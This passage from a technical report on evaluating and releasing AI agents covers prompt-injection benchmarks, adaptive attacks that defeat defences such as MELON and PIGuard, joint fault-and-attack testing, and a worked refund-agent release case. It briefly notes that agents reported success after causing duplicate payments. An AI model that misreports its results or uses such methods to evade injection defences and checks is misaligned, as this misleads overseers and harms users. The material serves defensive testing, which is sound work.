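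A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent can't do much. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) turned three ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests. On AppWorld, a set of simulated consumer apps, only 2.1% of attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, but it completed just 22.9% of the tasks when it wasn't under attack. No attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and it completed 33.7% of the tasks. An undefended agent using the same model as CaMeL completed 82.5%, but 50% of attacks on it succeeded.

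Some current models resist AgentDojo's original attacks without an added defence. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an attack success rate of 0.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Adding DRIFT, which limits an agent to steps derived from the user's request, reduced the share of tasks the model completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Because almost no attacks succeeded without DRIFT, the test could show how much it reduced task completion but very little of its security benefit.

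*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations don't report how often a defence blocks legitimate behaviour. It gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but has a 40% false alarm rate, which would make it impractical.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks shows how a defence handles those attacks, but an attacker can write new ones after the defence is in place. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences with automated attackers that repeatedly proposed a text, observed the result and revised the text. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

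| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request after untrusted text) | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker did. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes it to those results. One successful attack included text telling any system that was summarising to ignore the planted instructions, so the malicious tool call did not appear in the second run.

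Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers could make many attempts, and in some tests they saw a detector's confidence score. A stranger sending an email may lack these advantages. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank defences, but the gap between 2% and 96% is large enough to show that a low score on fixed attacks is poor evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

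Attackers with fewer advantages have since done well too. Ma and colleagues let their attacker see only whether an attack succeeded, and gave it six rounds to revise its attack on each target. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the success rate against the injection filter PIGuard rose from zero to 28.0%. Attacks succeeded less often against defences that limit the agent's actions, at 6.4% for DRIFT and 7.7% for Progent.

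The attack success rate also depended on how the user worded the request. Attacks on the agent with PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, but 54.2% when the user left the action to a document, such as a to-do list on a web page. Once a user has asked an agent to follow a document, a planted instruction can look like ordinary content. A security test that contains only precise requests will therefore underestimate how often attacks succeed against an agent whose users leave actions to documents.

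*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) used 16 cooperating agents as the attacker. The agents shared notes and their best attempts, and could make up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios. The most robust target, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and the full 320 in 66%. If the attempts had been independent, the 87% figure would imply that it withstood all 320 in about 74% of scenarios ($0.87^{320/150}$). The lower observed figure suggests that the attackers were learning as they went.

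The attacking agents in those runs also used Gemini 4 Argon. When three weaker Gemini models attacked the same target, it withstood 150 attempts in every scenario, so a team that had used one of them instead would have reported no successful attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals, such as making a tutoring assistant log someone's vital signs, and switched off Google's defences outside the model. Their figures therefore measure how readily a model follows a stranger's instructions, not how often a complete product would do harm. A model might refuse a harmful version of the same instruction.

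An attack that fails can be equally hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026) describes an automated attack that made no progress against most of the configurations tested. It doesn't count this as evidence of robustness, because the search itself may have failed. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a GPT model used as the attacker succeeded only 29% of the time because it refused to write some of the injections.

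The term "adaptive attacker" is ambiguous. *PIPETTE* (2026) separates attackers who know the defence from those who refine their text through repeated attempts. Testers should report which kind they used, along with the attacking model and the number of attempts.

### Four conditions

Separate fault and attack tests could miss a failure that occurs only when a fault and an attack happen together. A joint test runs the same tasks with the same model and harness under four conditions: normal operation, a fault, an attack, and a fault during an attack.

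Suppose a company is considering a filter that screens incoming mail for injections before the office assistant reads it. The fault is an outage of one of the assistant's supporting services, which include the filter once it is installed. The following numbers are invented:

| Condition | Tasks completed without filter | Tasks completed with filter | Attack success without filter | Attack success with filter |
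|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94% | 92% | – | – |
| Fault | 88% | 71% | – | – |
| Attack | 80% | 89% | 12% | 1% |
| Fault and attack | 75% | 68% | 13% | 11% |

An ordinary security test would compare the figures in the attack row, where the filter looks excellent because it prevents most attacks and lets the assistant finish more of its work. In the fault row, task completion falls by 17 percentage points because, in this example, the harness keeps waiting for the broken filter until some tasks run out of time.

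The last row shows a second defect. After waiting, the harness lets the mail through unchecked, so an outage raises attack success from 1% to 11%. Without the filter, the same outage raises it by one point. As with a weaker fallback model, an attacker who can cause the outage benefits from the higher success rate.

The choice of faults matters as much as the number of runs. The set should include requests that never arrive, actions that succeed without a confirmation, crashes followed by a restore, and outages of the gate, the filter and the approval classifier. The tester can time faults at random to estimate accidents, but in the attack conditions some should occur just as the malicious message arrives. A fault can also carry the attack. *INFUSE* (2026), an injection benchmark, plants some of its instructions in error messages and program output that appear while the agent is working.

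Testers should count harmful side effects in all four conditions. Double payments and overeager actions can happen without an attacker, and a benchmark that checks only whether the task is finished can miss them.

Few published tests combine faults and attacks. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses 1,280 runs to test the effects of repetition, reworded requests and faults, while AgentDojo and its successors focus on attacks. The shopping-agent experiment in which attackers made a safety check time out tests one case of the fourth condition.

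*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) comes close to a joint test of reliability and security. It tested four models on 12 workflows in which a security service failed, for a total of 1,296 runs. The agents often completed their tasks after losing the protection, which an ordinary fault test would record as a success. The results do not show how often an attacker could exploit that loss.

The same experiment shows why testers should check that a fault occurred. In one setting, only 11 of 36 runs with the model Qwen Plus encountered the injected failure. Counting the other 25 as successful recoveries would greatly overstate the agent's robustness.

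### How many runs are enough

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If $n$ independent runs all succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate $p$ comes from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

Related test cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeds, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on the attack success rate. But those attacks reuse 27 attacker goals. If success depends mainly on the goal, there are effectively 27 independent cases and the limit is about 10.5%. Neither limit applies to attacks unlike those in the test.

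Comparing two designs takes even more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 2,300 independent runs of each design. Repeating a few tasks many times can't fully replace running many different tasks, because the repeats show only how much the agent's results vary on those few.

A tester can study rare accidents in fewer runs by causing the fault in every run. Suppose the bank loses 0.1% of confirmations and the office assistant pays again in 5% of those cases. One payment in 20,000 would be a duplicate, and a few thousand ordinary runs would probably include none. If the tester forced a lost confirmation in each of 400 runs, about 20 would produce a duplicate. The team can then estimate the rate of duplicates in ordinary use by multiplying the 5% from the test by the 0.1% from the bank's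 records. Pan and colleagues include this kind of error injection in *accelerated testing*, a standard method in reliability engineering.

This multiplication doesn't work for attacks, because the attacker decides how often they occur.

### Grading the results

An agent's own report isn't a reliable way to grade a test run. In the duplicate-action experiments, agents usually reported success after causing a duplicate. AgentDojo instead uses ordinary code to inspect the simulated mailboxes and accounts after each run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided model graders partly because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the grader.

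Even code-based grades need careful reading. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful when the attacker's goal is met in the simulated environment. Wang and colleagues count it as successful when the agent requests a harmful tool call, even if the call doesn't succeed. A policy gate that blocked the call would therefore lower the attack success rate under AgentDojo's measure but not under Wang and colleagues'. Kurakin and colleagues compare text arguments by the characters they contain, ignoring their order, so a scrambled email address could count as a match.

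Benchmark answer keys can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Agents were significantly more accurate on the clean tasks, and most were better calibrated, because the full set penalised some confident answers that were right.

Some judgements, such as whether an email reveals private information, are hard to reduce to code. If a model grader catches a share $s$ of real violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless runs, the share it flags is

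$$sp + f(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the true violation rate. With $p$ = 1%, $s$ = 90% and $f$ = 2%, the grader flags 2.9% of runs, and about two-thirds of the flags are false. A team can correct for this if it knows $s$ and $f$, but the answer is sensitive to small errors. If the team believed that $f$ was 2.5%, it would estimate a violation rate of about 0.4% instead of 1%.

People should check a random sample of the runs that the grader passed as well as the ones it flagged. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none of them exploited the scoring. A grader from the same model family as the agent may also share the agent's mistakes.

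### Results from another harness

The same defence can perform very differently in another system. In Ma and colleagues' tests, adaptive attacks on PIGuard succeeded 4.6% of the time when the agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash and 28.0% when it was GPT-4o mini. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the stronger attacker succeeded against PIGuard 71% of the time. CaMeL completed a third of the AppWorld tasks but none of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, and it couldn't run with the simulated customers in another benchmark.

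The harness can contribute to such differences. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that another might give a qualitatively different reliability profile. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) adapted published defences to a single agent loop and cautions that its results may not hold for the original systems.

Li, however, found that the choice of harness hardly affected duplicate actions, apart from automatic retries. That is plausible for a protection such as an idempotency key, which the receiving service enforces. There is less reason to expect the harness to matter so little for a defence that depends on how it labels text, handles errors or decides when to stop.

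Pan and colleagues require teams to measure results for the exact configuration they will deploy, and to retest any affected part after changing a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow. Running a full adaptive attack after every edit would take a lot of work, so a team could run a short version of the four-condition test after each change and repeat the full one when it replaces the model, adds a tool that reads outside text, or changes the gate.

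## Recording trade-offs and deciding on release

After the tests, someone has to decide whether to release the agent. The record of that decision should include what the team gave up as well as what it gained. Otherwise, the next person to change the agent won't know which limits are essential.

### Google's template and the payment queue

According to *Design Tradeoffs*, a chapter of Google's book on secure and reliable systems (O'Reilly), Google's engineers fill in a design document before they start a project. Its reliability and security sections prompt them to arrange a production readiness review or security review where appropriate. Design reviews sometimes happen several quarters before anyone starts planning the launch.

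*Google's Design Document Template* includes questions about growth in data and traffic, how the system handles data loss and temporary outages, and which parts need backups. Engineers answer by describing the system, so reviewers still have to judge how much data loss is tolerable.

An answer to one review question can create a problem under another. In O'Reilly's example, an online shop uses an outside payment company to avoid holding card numbers. This improves security, but customers can't buy anything when the payment company is down, so the shop adds a queue to store purchases during an outage. A queue in working memory loses its contents in a crash, so the shop moves it to disk, which puts card data back on the shop's own machines. An insider could cut the connection to fill the queue, then copy it.

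A reliability reviewer who saw only the queue would probably approve it, and a security reviewer who had approved the payment company months earlier might never hear about the queue.

### The AWS lens

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, publishes a set of recommended practices called the Agentic AI Lens. AWS's *Appendix A* lists 30 practices under nine security questions and 33 under eight reliability questions. It also gives each practice a risk rating. Some practices appear in both parts:

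| Practice | Rating under security | Rating under reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum permissions | High | High |
| Detection of unusual behaviour | High | High |
| Human approval | High | High |
| Tracing actions across agents and services | Medium | High |
| Idempotent actions | Not listed | High |
| Defence against prompt injection | High | Not listed |

A security team that reviewed the design only for security could easily overlook a lack of idempotency, even though a customer who learns how to trigger a second refund can exploit it.

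The ratings don't resolve conflicts between practices. For example, AWS gives high ratings to both redundant memory stores and memory isolation, but every extra copy of an agent's memory is another place an attacker might read it. The team has to decide how many copies are worth protecting.

### Guidance from governments

Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, is the source of the advice to begin with low-risk tasks. The agencies also recommend that organisations:

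- define who owns each risk
- let designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval
- expand an agent's access in phases and reduce it after failures
- use STPA to analyse safety and security together

They advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but set no thresholds. They recommend that agents stop when uncertain and keep some functions running when something fails, so each organisation has to decide which ones. They acknowledge that weaknesses in current evaluation methods can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

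The US standards institute NIST plans one set of security controls for single agents and another for groups of agents. As of October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered only an outline for predictive AI. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI in general.) NIST lets organisations adopt whichever suggestions apply to them.

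NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work after an incident. The document defines a control incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an adversary directed, which excludes prompt injection. A company that runs agents should use the same response plan for control incidents and prompt injection, since it may have to stop the agent before it knows the cause.

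### A refund agent

Suppose an online bookshop wants an agent to handle refunds. The shop receives about 60 requests a day, and the average refund is €25. All figures in this example are invented.

The operating envelope covers logged-in customers, orders from the last 90 days, and refunds of up to €100 each and €2,500 in any 24 hours. Staff handle everything else. The agent can read messages, look up orders, request refunds and reply, but it keeps no memory between conversations. The envelope specifies the exact model, prompt and tool versions. Its assumptions are that any customer may write anything and that the payment company is honest.

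| Hazard | Control | Effect on reliability | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop refunds an item twice | One idempotency key per item, and a ledger that limits refunds to the price paid | Retries after a lost confirmation are safe | Repeated claims can't pay more than the price |
| The shop pays a refund it doesn't owe | Gate limits of €100 per refund and €2,500 in 24 hours | Large refunds wait for staff, and a busy day can use up the allowance | Limits the cost of false claims and injections |
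| Money goes to the wrong account | The refund tool takes an order number and always pays the original card | No misread account numbers, but staff must handle closed cards | Planted text can't redirect a payment |
| A customer doesn't receive a refund the shop owes | The harness queues order numbers while the gate is down | Refunds arrive late instead of never | Nothing goes through unchecked, and the queue holds no card details |
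| A reply reveals another customer's order | The harness opens only the logged-in customer's orders | Fewer mix-ups, but guest buyers must contact staff | A customer's message can't give the agent access to other people's orders |

The team then records the test evidence and what could still go wrong:

| Hazard | Test evidence | Remaining risk | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double refund | No duplicates in 600 runs with a lost confirmation | A duplicate in up to 0.5% of such cases (95% limit) | Head of engineering |
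| Refund not owed | Attackers obtained one in 6 of 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each | Up to €7,500 over a weekend | Head of finance |
| Wrong account | None in the same attacks | A fault or break-in at the payment company | Head of finance |
| Missing refund | All 50 queued refunds went through once after a gate outage | Long delays if an outage lasts for days | Head of customer service |
| Revealed order | None in the same attacks | A thief with a customer's password can see that customer's orders | Head of security |

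The €7,500 figure comes from the checking schedule. Finance reviews refunds at nine o'clock every weekday morning, so an attacker could use the full allowance three times between Friday's check and Monday's. The head of finance owns this risk because the loss would come out of the finance budget. An owner also needs the authority to stop the agent.

The team rejected a filter that would have held suspicious messages for staff. It stopped the attacks in five of the six scenarios where they had succeeded, but it also held 8% of genuine requests, or about five a day. Handling those would cost about €40 a day in staff time, at €8 each. False claims cost about €15 a day, according to the shop's records, so the filter would cost more than it saved even if it stopped them all.

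Past fraud is a poor guide to future attacks, but the filter wouldn't reduce the worst-case loss, because an attacker who got past it could still take €7,500. The head of finance therefore rejected the filter and recorded that the shop would reconsider it if false claims rose above €40 a day.

The shop releases the agent in stages. For two weeks, staff decide each request before they see the agent's proposal, which gives about 840 decisions to compare with the agent's. The agent may then pay refunds of up to €25 by itself, and later up to €100. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend limiting early use to tasks that require human confirmation, and keeping irreversible actions gated until the controls have worked in real use.

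The agencies recommend agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The orders contain names and addresses, so a strict reading of that guidance might still rule this agent out. If the shop goes ahead, it should record why it considers the risk low enough.

### Making the case for release

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. A *reliability case* is an assurance case that focuses on reliability. Pan and colleagues organise theirs under the intended function, operating envelope, definition of failure, metrics, test data, monitoring, and limits or conditions for renewal.

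Pan and colleagues fill one in for self-driving cars tested on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019. They define a failure as a disengagement, when a car leaves autonomous mode, which is different from a crash. Waymo's cars had 224 disengagements and Zoox's had 58, but Zoox's had about seven times as many per mile. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month. After allowing for the irregular variation in the counts, they couldn't distinguish this from no change, so they advised monitoring further rather than reporting progress. The bookshop should likewise record how many requests its agent handles, as well as how many go wrong.

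One claim in the bookshop's case is that, between finance's checks, the shop can't lose more than €7,500 to refunds it doesn't owe. The argument is that the gate allows at most €2,500 in any 24 hours, the agent has no other way to pay, and no more than 72 hours pass between checks. The evidence is tests of the gate, a list of every credential the agent can reach, and signed records of the checks. The claim lapses if somebody raises the limit, adds another payment tool or misses a check.

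A reviewer should look for cases where this argument fails. When Monday is a public holiday, 96 hours pass between checks and the possible loss rises to €10,000. The team could make the gate pause automatic refunds after 72 hours without a signed check. Some customers would wait until Tuesday for their refunds, but the claim would no longer depend on anyone remembering the holiday. The argument also covers only the loss up to the next check, so if finance overlooks the fraud on Monday, the losses continue.

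### What to repeat after a change

AWS warns that changes to models, prompts, tools or data sources can introduce new failure modes or security issues. The assurance case shows which evidence depends on the part that changed, which helps a team decide how much of the review to repeat.

| Change | Why old evidence may lapse | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may misread different requests and resist different attacks | All tests of the agent's decisions, including the full adaptive attack |
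| New prompt | A small edit can change how the model treats a customer's claims | A sample of past requests and a short attack test; the full set if the refund rules change |
| New tool | It may add hazards, side effects or untrusted text | The hazard analysis and gate tests for that tool, then tests of the whole agent; the full attack if it reads outside text |
| Wider permission | It raises the possible loss or admits new kinds of request | The worst-case calculation, tests at the new limit, and the owner's approval |

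The €7,500 limit still holds with a new model because software enforces it regardless of the model's output, but the result of 6 scenarios in 40 no longer applies. If the shop instead raises the limit per refund from €100 to €250, the possible weekend loss stays the same because the daily allowance hasn't changed. But the agent will now decide on refunds for boxed sets and rare books that weren't in its tests.

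Even a tighter permission needs a short test, because a blocked agent may fail at legitimate work or look for another route.

Some changes happen without a release. AWS gives high ratings to detecting unplanned configuration changes and keeping versions that a team can restore. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends immediate alerts when an agent's permissions change, as well as scheduled reviews whose frequency depends on risk.

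Permission decisions can also go out of date while the agent is running. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent that relies on authorisation decisions saved at start-up. An attacker compromises its scheduling plug-in, uses account functions that should have required a new check, and then reaches other agents that handle billing and refunds. The bookshop's gate should therefore check permissions on every call.

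### One score or separate minimum standards

A single score makes designs easy to rank but can hide a serious weakness. Suppose design A completes 80% of genuine requests and resists attackers in 85% of scenarios, while design B completes 99% and resists attackers in 70%. The average is 82.5% for A and 84.5% for B, so B ranks higher even though attackers succeed against it twice as often.

Separate minimum standards prevent this. The bookshop could require that at least 90% of genuine requests succeed and that attackers succeed in no more than 15% of scenarios. Neither design would pass, so the team would need to improve A's reliability or B's security.

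Minimum standards can be arbitrary too. Attacks on the refund agent succeeded in 6 of 40 scenarios, which is exactly the 15% limit, so one more success would have made it fail. Even if the scenarios are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate runs from about 7% to 29%. The strictest standards are better based on limits that software enforces, such as the maximum loss before the next check.

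A combined measure is still useful for choosing among designs that meet every standard. The bookshop converted the filter's delays and the fraud it might prevent into euros so that it could compare them. This works for small refunds but less well for a leaked address, because the shop would have to invent a price for the customer's privacy.

### Joint teams and specialist reviews

A joint team is more likely to notice a conflict like the one over the payment queue, and it can settle it before anyone writes the code. O'Reilly describes a Google web framework whose developers worked with the reliability and security teams throughout design and implementation. For each new application, the framework prevents many common web vulnerabilities and sets up monitoring automatically.

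Separate reviews make it easier to go into depth, because few people know both how to design an adaptive attack and how a payment ledger recovers from a crash. A separate reviewer is also less likely to accept a weak control just because the team has already agreed on it. But two reviewers can approve incompatible designs, or each assume the other has checked for double refunds.

A sensible arrangement for the refund agent is one shared list of hazards and controls, with a reliability specialist and a security specialist testing the agent separately. Each should be able to block the release if the agent misses a minimum standard in their field. They should then meet to review every control that helps reliability but harms security, or the reverse, and the risk owner should decide any remaining disagreement.

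The evidence that joint reviews prevent more incidents than separate ones is weak. O'Reilly's chapter reports that, in Google's experience, adding security and reliability late usually slows teams down and can create new risks, but the chapter gives no incident rates. The national cyber agencies recommend analysing safety and security together, but they don't compare the results of joint and separate reviews. Google's estimate of the outages its Zero Touch Prod programme could have prevented is about a set of controls, not a way of organising reviews.

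Pan and colleagues conclude that good information, memory management and limits on actions are sound engineering practices, but that nobody has yet quantified how these controls affect reliability in deployment. Most of the studies they draw on are preprints that use simulated tasks or faults the researchers constructed.

A company comparing joint with separate reviews would need about 2,300 agents under each to detect a drop from 2% to 1% in the share of agents with a serious incident within a year. A smaller company could count less serious events, such as blocked double refunds or late design changes, per request. It should randomly assign agents to each kind of review, because teams might otherwise choose joint reviews for their riskiest agents and make those reviews look ineffective.
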